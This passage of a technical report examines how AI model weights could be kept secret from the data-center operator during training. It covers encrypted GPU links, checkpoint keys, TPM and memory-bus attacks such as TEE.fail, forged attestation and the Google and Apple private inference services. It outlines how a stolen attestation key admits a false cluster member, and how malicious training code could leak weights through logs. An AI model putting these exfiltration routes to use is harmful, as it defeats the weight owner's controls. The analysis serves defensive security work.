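| 2 GPUs, default settings | 2 to 17 times as long |
| 4 GPUs, default settings, average of six models | 8.7 times |
| 4 GPUs, default settings, GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times |
| 8 GPUs, default settings, GPT-2-XL | 81.8 times |
| 2 GPUs, larger batches, GPT-2-XL | 1.6 times |
| 4 GPUs, larger batches, GPT-2-XL | 3 times |
| 2 GPUs, fully sharded, GPT-2-XL | 1.2 times |

Sending fewer, larger batches made the biggest difference. Raising the batch limit to 400 MB cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9, and each encrypted transfer took only 60 percent longer. Encryption on these GPUs evidently added a large fixed delay to each message.

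These slowdowns are much higher than those on current hardware. The emulation ran encryption as ordinary GPU software, and GPT-2-XL processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to hide the delays. On a real eight-GPU Blackwell server in 2026, protection lengthened 16-bit training steps by 11 to 13 percent, which is a better estimate of the slowdown within one server.

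Neither study measured training across servers. Lee and colleagues expected encryption on the main processors to become the bottleneck there, because the data has to pass through them. No published measurement appears to exist, but the speeds above allow a rough estimate.

In one fully sharded training step, a server gathers 2 TB of weights for the forward pass and 2 TB for the backward pass, then exchanges about 2 TB of gradients. The figures in the table are for software that does each transfer once, at full link speed.

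| Layout | Data per server | Direct path, 400 GB/s | Detour through the processor, 80 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded | 6 TB | 15 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 16 pipeline stages, sharded within each | 375 GB | 0.9 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

If the arithmetic in each step took 20 seconds and the transfers could run entirely in the background, the direct path would cause no delay in either layout. With the detour, the fully sharded step would take 75 seconds, while the pipelined one would still take 20. Real software can't run all its transfers in the background, so these estimates are optimistic. They still suggest that confidential training across today's servers is feasible if engineers arrange the model so that the servers exchange less data, which also reduces what any one server can access.

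Larger protected racks help in a similar way. A Vera Rubin rack could hold a full copy of the model and its training state, gather layers over its internal links, and send other racks only gradients, which would still need encryption.

### Checkpoints that any member can open

A checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model takes up 12 TB, or about 12 GB for each of 1,000 servers. Each server encrypts its part before saving it, so the operator's storage system needs no changes and is one of the easiest parts of the fleet to reuse.

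Fleet programs tend to tie secrets to one machine, but a training run that resumes after a failure may use different servers or divide the model differently. The key to a checkpoint must therefore be available to any current member of the cluster and to nobody else. A key service controlled by the weight owner can enforce this with the same membership list that governs the network keys.

Google's Confidential mode for Hyperdisk Balanced partly extends this protection to storage. Google says it combines the company's offload processors, confidential computing and a hardware key service so that sensitive keys are processed only inside a TEE. Google also commissioned or published an outside review of the cryptography. However, Google still controls the storage hardware and the key service, which is a drawback for a weight owner worried about Google itself.

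Even when checkpoints are encrypted, the operator can return an old one and present it as the latest. That could waste weeks of training or bring back a version the weight owner had discarded. Members need a trustworthy record of the latest checkpoint's number and hash. SENTRA provides one by keeping model parameters in a versioned store inside TEEs.

Restoring an old checkpoint can also endanger secrecy. Common encryption methods combine a key with a counter that must never repeat under that key. If a restored run reused old counter values with the same key, the operator could compare the two ciphertexts and learn how the underlying weights differed. Encrypting each checkpoint with a new key avoids this.

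### Logs and debugging

Operators depend on logs, crash reports and remote tools to keep thousands of machines running. Most of this can continue on the host because temperatures, power use and network errors don't contain weights. Information from inside the TEE is riskier because a crash report may include a copy of memory, and a log message can contain any number the training software writes to it.

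If 1,000 servers each write only 1 KB of log data per second, the cluster produces about 86 GB of logs a day. Malicious training code could use those logs to smuggle out the 4-bit version of the weights in six days. If RAND's proposed limit of about 3 KB per second applied to the whole cluster, each server could write only about 3 bytes per second.

The operator could receive a few fixed fields, such as whether a GPU has failed and which part to replace. Running the cluster takes more information than that, so most logs should go to the weight owner in encrypted form. Crash reports should leave a machine only when encrypted under a key that the weight owner holds. The weight owner also has to restrict its own engineers' access to these reports, because they could otherwise read weights in them.

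Because confidential mode turns off GPU profiling, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* recommends that engineers rely on processor-side profiling and overall throughput. These measurements can show that a server is slow, but often not why.

### An early training accelerator

The idea of confidential training on dedicated chips is older than NVIDIA's products. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes ITX, an experimental extension for a chip made by the British company Graphcore. The first chips with the extension date from 2020.

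ITX could train a model without trusting the host processor at all, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs depend on a driver in the processor's TEE. Graphcore's compiler fixed every data transfer before the program started, which left the host few decisions it could abuse. Engines on the chip encrypted traffic at the full speed of its PCIe connection. When the program saved a checkpoint, all the weights left the chip in one encrypted stream.

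On a development board with standard training tasks, ITX added less than 5 percent to the running time, and the extension took up less than 1 percent of the chip's area. However, the prototype didn't encrypt the links between accelerators, and a large cluster needs that protection most. Vaswani and colleagues said future chips could add this encryption and that significant work remained before production. ITX is useful now mainly as evidence that a chipmaker can add strong isolation with little overhead if it designs for it early, which is relevant to Google's and Amazon's custom chips.

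### How much of this anyone has used

No AI developer appears to have publicly described training a frontier-scale model on a cluster whose operator cannot read the weights. A lab might keep such a run secret, but there is no sign of one in the available products or published tests either.

The examples in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* concern finished models. Apple plans to use protected NVIDIA GPUs for server-side inference, Deepgram and Fortanix protect a voice model while it runs, and Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on customers' premises. NVIDIA says the technology protects data and models "during inference and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. NVIDIA also says Confidential Bare Metal lets AI labs deploy models securely on infrastructure they control.

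Fine-tuning a model on one protected server is possible today, and a large model may fit on one protected rack once tenants can rent one. To train across many servers, engineers would have to assemble the membership service, the key service and the network encryption themselves. The 2026 Blackwell study, which used eight GPUs in one server and models of up to about 43 billion parameters, seems to be the largest published test of confidential training on real hardware.

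## An operator with physical access to the hardware

Locked cages, guards, cameras and badge readers limit who can open a server in a data center, but the operator runs them all, so they protect the weights from almost everyone except the operator. A dishonest technician has to finish before a colleague notices, whereas the operator can record a server as faulty, keep it in a workshop for a week and then return it to the rack. The operator also has plenty of identical machines to practice on, and it controls the host's kernel, which the attacker must modify in some physical attacks.

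### The wire between the processor and the security chip

Fleet operators already acknowledge that the bus between the processor and a separate security chip, such as a TPM, is a physical weak point. Caliptra avoids this bus, but servers with Caliptra may still keep some measurements and secrets in a TPM.

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft released for public comment in May, proposes a defense against an attacker who can watch the bus, drop or change individual commands, send their own, and make the processor boot firmware of their choosing. Such an attacker may not have to touch the server, because some boards already have small programmable chips on this bus, and someone who takes one over remotely could use it as an interposer.

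An attacker can make a server with a compromised bootloader look approved by redirecting the true measurement to a decoy TPM and sending the expected one to the real TPM. The real TPM later signs a record showing the approved bootloader. The draft prevents this by requiring an authenticated session between the real TPM and the chip that sends it measurements.

1. A root of trust inside the processor package measures the early boot firmware and derives a key from the result, following the DICE pattern.
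2. The firmware adds the TPM's identity key to these measurements. This changes the processor's own key and puts the TPM's identity into its certificate.
3. The firmware uses the new key to open an encrypted session with the TPM, normally over SPDM.
4. If a command goes missing or arrives altered, the firmware closes the session and has the root of trust disable the key until the next reset.
5. A remote verifier examines the certificates of both chips and decides whether they belong together.

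A decoy now shows up in the certificate as the wrong TPM, and compromised early firmware gets a different key. Each later boot stage also compares the TPM's identity with the one the previous stage recorded, which exposes a TPM swap partway through startup.

An operator can also reset the TPM alone, which clears its registers, and then write a clean record into them. To detect this, the early firmware leaves a marker in the TPM that a reset erases, then gives up access to the only key that could recreate it. The Trusted Computing Group still prefers that servers keep their measurements inside the processor package where possible.

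The draft excludes attacks that read secrets from the processor's memory, open either chip's package, or steal the root secrets from which the two chips' keys are derived. It also excludes interposers between the processors of a multi-processor server. Those limits are sensible for a document about one bus, but model weights pass through memory, not the TPM. An operator also has little reason to forge measurements of its own servers when it can sign any image it wants.

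The draft also assumes a trustworthy remote verifier. Nothing pairs the processor and the TPM in advance, so the verifier relies on a platform certificate that lists which chips belong to which machine. In a fleet program, the operator owns that verifier, so a weight owner would have to run its own verifier and find a source of platform certificates it trusts.

### Reading a confidential server's memory bus

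Confidential computing also has an exposed bus, because the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory but the ciphertext still travels to memory modules on the circuit board. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that relies on monitoring this traffic. It followed two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, by a few weeks (The Hacker News, *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack*, 2025). The earlier two worked only on servers with DDR4 memory (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5.

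All of these attacks benefit from a design choice in the processor, which always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognize repeats, and enough repeats can reveal a secret key that the software is using. Intel's older technology for PCs didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to 1 TB on servers, which is closer to what training software needs.

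The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. Schneier describes an attack that takes three minutes once the hardware is in place. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. An operator could have afforded either, so the lower price matters more to weight owners who had assumed that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out the attack.

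| Hardware | What the researchers obtained | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, fifth generation | The key that certifies a machine's attestation, taken from a fully updated machine | Signing false evidence for any software |
| AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores | Signing keys from a cryptographic library in a confidential virtual machine | Impersonating the software that used those keys |
| NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode | No GPU key, but a genuine GPU report borrowed from another computer | Passing attestation while running the workload unprotected |

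AMD's newest chips have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from someone watching the bus.

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update. SC Media, a security news site, reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

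The chipmakers say server TEEs belong in data centers, where the operator provides physical security. This is reasonable for outside intruders but circular when the operator is the threat, because the protection would then depend on the operator's own guards. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of a news report, adds that the makers don't prominently state that they exclude physical attacks. They also promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, complained in the report that customers find it hard to know what they are buying. The processors in the table still don't meet RAND's 2024 condition that a TEE must resist physical attack.

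*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack, from May, that needs no interposer. It uses only software to extract the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation, derive their attestation keys. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip, then read the seed through a flaw in the circuit that controls its fuses. Fuses are permanent, so an update might block the attack but couldn't replace a seed that someone had already copied.

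Similar leaks have exposed model weights directly. A 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted them by analyzing ciphertext, according to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog.

### What one stolen attestation key opens

TEE.fail doesn't read the GPU's memory, which sits inside the GPU's package. The operator could get the weights more easily by using a stolen attestation key to add a false member to the cluster.

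In the 1,000-server cluster described earlier, the operator could extract the attestation key from one server, start the training image on an unprotected machine, and use the key to sign evidence that describes a confidential virtual machine. The weight owner's key service would admit the machine and give it the same keys as any other member, because the signature is valid, the certificates lead to Intel, the measurement is correct and the nonce is fresh.

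In a fully sharded run, that machine then receives nearly the whole model. If it also gets the checkpoint key, the operator can decrypt the checkpoints already in its storage system. This attack works even if the other 999 servers are uncompromised. Patidar and colleagues' network includes the GPU's report in the evidence that the processor signs, but this doesn't help when the operator can forge the processor's signature.

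Sharing one secret among all members creates a similar risk even without forged evidence. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million, gave every validating machine the same master key inside a TEE. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key by watching its memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A training cluster could reduce this risk by encrypting each pipeline stage's checkpoint under a different key. With 16 stages, one false member would get about a sixteenth of the model.

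*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the chipmaker's certificate ties a key to the unique identity of the processor it came from. A forger with a stolen key can therefore impersonate only that processor. If the cluster admits any genuine chip, a key from any vulnerable server will work, including one the attacker bought. If it admits only the 1,050 chips on a list, the key has to come from one of those. That is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but the operator has all 1,050 chips in its building.

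### Connections that reach the wrong machine

A key service must also know which machine is at the other end of its connection. In ordinary TLS, a certificate names the server. Attested TLS combines TLS with attestation. Two designs for it, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard, replace the certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns what software is running but not whose server it is.

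*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that someone who controls the network can divert such a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This does little harm if every TEE is secure, but an attacker who compromises one TEE anywhere can use it to receive connections meant for all the others. A data center operator is well placed to divert connections because it controls the local network.

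*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, distinguishes diversion from relay attacks. For diversion, an attacker needs the attestation key of any one machine. In a relay attack, the attacker instead obtains the secret that links evidence to a connection, then presents a genuine machine's evidence as their own. One relay vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

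SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) partly conflates the two attacks. It reports that none of seven methods of linking evidence to a connection stopped relay attacks, and that the problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems.

Sardar proposes a fix for both. After an ordinary TLS handshake, the server produces evidence that includes a fresh nonce and a value derived from that connection's keys. Sardar knows of no attack on this method, though work on a formal proof continues. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead has the server prove that its key material for the current connection came from inside the TEE. The client still checks the server's identity separately, because a valid identity and valid evidence are not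 enough if they belong to different machines.

These fixes protect better against outsiders than against the operator. An outsider with a stolen attestation key still lacks the private key behind the server's certificate. But if the certificate names only the operator, any of the operator's machines can present it. The weight owner should therefore issue a certificate to each member and check that the attestation evidence names the expected chip. A false member using the key of a listed chip would still pass this check, because its evidence names that chip.

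### A record of where each chip is

A processor maker's signature establishes that a chip is genuine but not who has it or where it is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) raised this problem months before TEE.fail. Users can't judge the risk of physical attack if the evidence doesn't identify the machine's operator.

Google's hardware model and Microsoft's database of chip identities already contain much of the missing record. An operator could add the identities of its processors and GPUs, so that each entry ties a chip to a server, a rack and a site. A membership service could then refuse a genuine chip if its entry lists it at another site or under repair.

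Several designs turn this kind of record into signed evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses a similar certificate for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and checking the certificate took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. AMD can also issue attestation keys specific to a registered cloud provider.

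*Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the chipmaker's evidence with a TPM from the data center operator as a second root of trust. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of several independent organizations, goes furthest. Its members share a register of chips and their locations, and they add a machine only by majority vote. The safeguards include members witnessing the hardware in person.

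| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it adds | Could the operator falsify it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attestation certificate | The chipmaker | The chip is genuine | Only with a stolen key |
| Intel's ownership statement or TEE Anchor | The owner, or a party acting for it | The chip belongs to a named organization | Yes |
| AMD's keys for cloud providers | AMD, for machines the provider chooses | The evidence comes from that provider's machine | Yes, by choosing a machine in a workshop |
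| Data Center Execution Assurance | The chipmaker and the operator | The TEE is tied to a TPM the operator recognizes | Yes, for the operator's part |
| Proof of Cloud register | Several organizations | Others confirmed the chip's location | Not at registration, but it could move the chip later |

The main objection to relying on the inventory is that the operator controls it. An operator can move a server from rack 12 to a workshop and leave the inventory entry unchanged. Bronk and colleagues state that an ownership statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines, even those who get in through the organization's own mismanagement.

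These records can also become outdated even if nobody is dishonest. Intel's tool makes an ownership statement valid for five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Their format has no built-in way to revoke a single statement. They recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands, which gives it a new identity that no longer matches the old statement.

An inventory is more useful if the operator has to hand over a copy before training begins, because the operator then can't quietly add a chip from elsewhere. Fitting a device beneath a memory module normally means switching the server off, which ends the confidential virtual machine, so the membership service would detect that the server had left. The weight owner could refuse to readmit any such server until someone it trusts has inspected it. This would be expensive in a large run because servers fail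 regularly, and the cluster would need more spares.

None of this detects hardware that the operator tampered with before making the list. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* suggests adding intrusion detection and having an outside party certify the hardware's location and that it hasn't been tampered with. Apple already has an outside observer monitor the hardware inventory for its AI servers.

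The inventory is more useful to a company that trains on its own fleet, where the suspects are technicians or small groups of staff. The company can assign the inventory to a team that has no access to the servers and prevent the technicians from editing it. The chipmakers' assumption that the operator will guard the hardware then largely holds.

### Whether a weight owner can avoid trusting the host

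The Confidential Computing Consortium says an underlying assumption of the field is that the host is not trusted. But deeglaze, an engineer who works on confidential computing at Google, disagrees in a personal blog post, *Move fast, make shit*: "You have to trust your host service, because there is no unbreakable system." The cloud provider decides where each job runs, so once it has extracted one machine's secrets, it can send a chosen customer's work to that machine. Strong isolation makes this more expensive but doesn't stop an attacker with enough skill, money and motivation.

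deeglaze still thinks the added expense is worthwhile, partly because it limits what a host can do under secret legal pressure. A host whose staff can't read a customer's memory would have to build a back door or attack the hardware to comply, and either could leave traces. For a large company, $1,000 of equipment is a trivial part of that cost. The larger risk is that several people would know about it, and any of them might talk.

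Inspections can raise that risk further. Suppose outside inspectors open 50 of the 1,000 servers, chosen at random. If the operator has tampered with one server, the inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the operator needs a device in each of 16 pipeline stages, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 56 percent. Separate keys for each stage therefore make tampering easier to detect and limit what a single server exposes.

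An operator that steals an attestation key can remove the equipment it used the same day, leaving nothing for inspectors to find, and can keep using the key for as long as the cluster accepts that chip. The only trace in the weight owner's own records might be that the server was off for a while, so the rule on readmitting servers matters more than inspections.

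## Two inference services that combine fleet integrity with confidentiality

Two services in Google's data centers already combine fleet checks with protection of data from the operator. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to process its users' data without being able to read it. In June 2026, Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute service to servers in Google Cloud. Both services protect users' data during inference, and neither trains a model. Google owns the model and runs the machines for Private AI Compute, like a lab that trains on its own fleet. Apple is a tenant in Google Cloud, so it has to protect data from Google.

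### How a request travels through Private AI Compute

A phone uses Private AI Compute when a task needs a larger Gemini model than the phone can run. The request may include end-to-end encrypted messages or the contents of the screen, which Google previously kept on the device.

1. The request passes through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
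2. The phone opens an encrypted session with a frontend server, which runs in a TEE on an AMD processor.
3. The frontend passes the request to other servers in TEEs, which choose a machine with TPUs to run the model.
4. The answer returns through a safety filter, which also runs in a TEE.

The TPU machines use what Google calls a hardened TPU platform. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), it has "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE". It runs only attested programs and gives administrators no command-line shell from which to start others. An AMD TEE relies on the processor to keep the host out of a virtual machine's memory, whereas much of the protection on the TPU machines seems to come from limits on what the host can run, which is closer to AWS's Nitro design.

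Google says that administrators can't access user data even in an emergency. This is stricter than the controls on its ordinary fleet, where engineers can override Binary Authorization during an outage.

The servers check each other using evidence that comes largely from the fleet integrity program, including measurements anchored in Titan. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), describes the procedure.

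1. A server generates a key pair when it starts.
2. It sends attestation evidence to Borg Prime, the central system that manages tasks across Google's network.
3. Borg Prime checks the evidence against Google's internal reference values. If they match, it signs a short-lived token for the server's public key.
4. Two servers verify each other's tokens before they exchange user data.

The phone's software has a built-in Google public key. Google's key service, Keystore, holds the matching private key and uses it for a frontend server only if that server has a token from Borg Prime. The phone therefore checks one key and relies on Google's services to use the private key only for approved servers.

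### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, starting in April 2025. They used 21 days for the overall architecture, 20 for the encryption and attestation between servers, and 44 for selected components, including the relay, the frontend's source code and the log of approved software. The remaining 15 went to the public report. The review went deeper than NCC's review of Nitro, which covered only the design.

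NCC's review didn't cover the AMD-based confidential computing platform, the phone apps, or the implementation of the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. It considered the TPU platform only as part of the architecture, so it is weak evidence for Google's claim that the platform is comparable to a TEE.

Anderson and colleagues list eleven findings, none above medium risk. Two of the three medium-risk findings could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory. The third could let someone at Google link a person's login to an anonymous request by comparing their times, if that person was the only one using the service at that moment. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes this difficult.

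NCC also reviewed how administrators repair the servers. Google has one set of access rules for when staff repair a server and a stricter set for when the service is running. According to Google, entering the repair state requires a fresh installation, and staff can't use it to read data while the service is loaded. A maintenance image should work this way, so that engineers get their tools only on a machine that holds no secrets. NCC judged the rules appropriate but didn't test whether Google had implemented them as described.

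Another control limits which other Google services the programs may contact. NCC reviewed more than 370 of these connections. Google's team acknowledged that the limits guard against mistakes and that a malicious program could ignore them.

NCC concluded that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders, and that their data could be exposed only if Google decided to expose it "as a whole organization". NCC considered this power unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can add a hidden channel to it. It ruled out both computing on encrypted data and splitting the work among several companies, because modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle.

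That argument is sound for the chips, but NCC's own example of how Google might abuse its power doesn't require a special chip. In that example, Borg Prime would issue a fraudulent token to a modified frontend server, which would then send a copy of the user's data elsewhere. Google could do this because it controls the verifier and the reference values as well as the hardware. A different design could take the verifier and the reference values out of Google's control.

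### Who could notice a different image

Suppose Google's management approves a frontend image that copies every request to another server. Borg Prime accepts the image because its measurement is now among the reference values, and Keystore decrypts the session. The phone receives the expected key and sends the data.

In November 2025, few outsiders had a chance of noticing if Google changed what an application program did. Google published a hash of each program in a public ledger before the program handled traffic. If Google published the changed program's hash, outsiders could see that something had changed but not what the program did. If Google left the hash out, finding the discrepancy would require evidence from the running servers, and Anderson and colleagues report that auditors needed Google's permission to access the systems that held it.

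The audit procedure had flaws too. Google's instructions didn't explain how to confirm that the approvals were signed with the right keys. NCC also couldn't tell whether the log covered all the configuration files that affect security. A change to one of these could weaken a server without changing the hash of any program. Google's own engineers were better placed to notice a bad image, but in this case management would have told them to approve it.

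Google has since addressed part of this. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by September Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Google also plans for each device to check, before it sends any personal data, that the server's software is genuine and that nobody has changed it.

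A public record of this kind works best if every device rejects software that isn't in it. Google then can't secretly give one user a special image, because it would first have to publish that image's hash in the record. Others also need to keep copies of the record, or the operator could show different versions to different people.

Even so, a hash helps reviewers only if they can connect it to source code. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* pointed out in late 2025 that Google hadn't published any source code for the service and that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for theirs.

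### Apple's requirements on Google's servers

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips, in data centers it controlled. The extension to Google Cloud handles the most demanding requests, including complex reasoning and tasks where the model uses other software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* restates the original five requirements. The servers must keep no user data after a request, and technical means must enforce the privacy promises. Nobody may have privileged access to a running server, an attacker must not be able to single out a particular user, and outsiders must be able to verify all this.

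The foundation is the kind of confidential virtual machine described earlier, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode.

Google's Titan chip helps ensure the integrity of the boot process and of the hardware platform, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). It doesn't encrypt the virtual machine's memory or hide a user's request from the host. Titan has the same role throughout Google's fleet, but on an ordinary server only Google's own verifiers use its evidence. Here it is part of a system that has to satisfy a tenant.

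Apple then added several protections, most of which it needs because Google runs the building.

Confidential virtual machines are normally designed to protect against a hostile host without checking what software it runs. Apple considers this insufficient because an attacker who controls the host can look for side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. Apple therefore counts everything from the firmware and host operating system to the application as software it must trust, and requires all of it to be open to inspection and free of privileged access. Apple and Google built an open-source host stack to meet these requirements. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that attestation covers both the host and the guest.

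This effectively gives a tenant the result of a fleet integrity check. A server that booted the maintenance image from the earlier example should fail, because its host isn't running the published software.

**The hardware record.** Apple maintains a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service. Entries can only be added, as in Azure confidential ledger, whereas Google can edit its ordinary hardware model. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes the ledger as tracking every component independently of Google's attestation, which goes further than Apple's wording. Like any inventory, the ledger can't show whether someone has opened a server since it was listed.

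For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires software attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A forger with a stolen Intel key would then also need to defeat another company's root of trust. Apple doesn't say which vendors it pairs for which component.

Apple's remaining additions are to the software inside the virtual machines, and many come from its own servers. A separate process reads the network data for each request, so a malicious request has less to attack. Requests share the inference software, which runs only briefly before a fresh copy replaces it. Apple keeps the service's attested keys in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the program that handles requests doesn't directly expose the keys.

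Apple alone approves the software, and its devices refuse anything it hasn't signed. In June, Apple promised to publish all the binaries, give researchers tools for inspecting them, and offer access to live servers in a special research mode through its bug bounty program. It said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, and it planned an updated security guide for later in the year.

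#### A legal demand to Google

InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple. If the design works as described, Google could read the requests only by installing different host software, which attestation should detect, or by attacking the hardware. A government could demand more of Apple because Apple can sign a new image, but Apple would have to publish that image before its devices accepted it.

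### The two designs compared

| Question | Private AI Compute | Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines? | Google | Google |
| Who approves the code? | Google | Apple |
| Who verifies a server? | Google's own services. Phones check a key that Google guards and are due to check the software as well | The user's device, which accepts only software that Apple has approved |
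| What can outsiders inspect? | Hashes of the programs, and since September 2026 a public record of the server software | All binaries, the open-source host stack, and live servers in research mode, as Apple promised in June |
| What physical protection do the companies claim? | Guarded buildings, memory encryption, and limits on which memory devices can read | A hardware ledger and roots of trust from two vendors, in Google's guarded buildings |

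The designs use similar cryptography but differ mostly in how many companies would have to cooperate in a theft. In Private AI Compute, Google approves the code and runs the machines. In Apple's service, Apple approves the code but doesn't run the machines, and Google has access to them but no power to approve code. Either company could still attempt a theft there on its own, but Google would have to attack the hardware and Apple would have to publish the software image it used.

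In a June talk summarized by Converge Digest, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, divided cloud AI services into four levels. The lowest relies on written policies. The next adds measured boot and tamper-resistant logs, and the third adds public verification and user anonymity. The highest adds defenses against side channels and tampered hardware. At launch, Private AI Compute had the third level's anonymity but not its public verification. Apple devised this scale, and the top level closely matches its own design.

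Neither company claims that its hardware would resist a determined physical attack by Google itself. Apple's rules make an attack like TEE.fail more difficult, because the attack requires control of the kernel, which an approved host wouldn't give the attacker. But Google could take a server out of service, boot another kernel on it and extract the Intel key. The second root of trust would then have to stop the forgery. If that root is Google's own Titan, the two-vendor rule is stronger against outsiders than against Google. An NVIDIA root would be a better second check, although TEE.fail passed GPU attestation by borrowing a report from another machine.

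### What changes when the workload is training

Apple's separation of roles would suit a weight owner that rents servers. The owner could approve the training image, require attestation of the host as well as the guest, and keep an append-only record of the hardware. Much of the rest of both designs depends on features of inference that training lacks.

#### State that lasts for months

An inference server needs a user's request for only a few seconds. Both services then discard the data, so an attacker who takes over a server can't read earlier requests. During training, the weights stay in memory throughout the run, and the checkpoints stay on disk even longer.

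Both services also make it hard for an attacker to target a particular person. If an attacker controls one of 1,000 inference servers and requests are spread evenly, that server receives about 0.1 percent of them, and the attacker can't choose whose requests those are. Training has no comparable protection, because a fully sharded run sends nearly the whole model to every server.

Google is adding long-term memory to Private AI Compute, which kept nothing between tasks until September. Pogorelec explains that each user's data will be kept in encrypted storage, with keys held only on the user's devices. When the model needs the data, the device connects to a TEE, which decrypts the data, handles the request, saves anything new and encrypts everything again.

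Checkpoint keys can't depend on a person's device in this way, because a training run may fail overnight and have to restart unattended. A cluster instead needs an automated key service that is always ready to release them, which makes the service an attractive target. Keeping keys in a separate virtual machine with no outside input, as Apple does, would help protect checkpoint keys on the training servers. Apple also frequently replaces the running software, but this suits training less well, because a training program can restart only from a checkpoint, and each restart means loading terabytes of data.

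#### Code that changes every day

Public inspection works best when software stays the same long enough for people to read it. Suppose engineers change the training code once a day during a 90-day run, and a reviewer needs two days for each change. The review would take 180 person-days, nearly twice what NCC spent on Private AI Compute. Either the run would have to wait for the reviewers, or the reviewers would approve changes they hadn't properly read.

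A lab also won't want to publish its training code, which may be as valuable to a competitor as the weights. It could publish only hashes and have reviewers read the source in confidence, as S.A.F.E. does for device firmware.

One way to reduce the work is to divide the software in two. The lower part would contain the operating system, drivers, network encryption and checkpoint code. It would change rarely, so outsiders could review it thoroughly. The upper part would be the training program, which engineers could change freely because the lower part would let out only encrypted checkpoints and a small amount of monitoring data. This limit has to be outside the training program's control. Google's limits on outbound connections wouldn't be enough, since a malicious program can ignore them.

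#### Debugging

Google turned off core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory saved when it crashes, in the programs that handle user data. NCC watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three of these programs, and no dump appeared. The crash tool still showed the programs' error messages, which could contain user data. Google told NCC that it removes everything from these messages except text that the programmers wrote in advance.

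That rule suits inference, where a fixed phrase such as "request failed" is often enough. Training engineers need numbers, because they watch the model's error and the size of the gradients to see whether a run is going wrong. RAND's proposed limit of about 3 KB per second would allow this. If each training step takes 20 seconds, the cluster can report 60 KB per step, or about 15,000 four-byte numbers. That is plenty for charts, but copying one server's memory at that rate would take far too long.

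Engineers could reproduce ordinary programming errors on separate machines, as those at AWS do. This approach works less well for a fault that appears only after weeks of training on thousands of machines, because engineers would need the real weights to reproduce it.

### Evidence from smaller services

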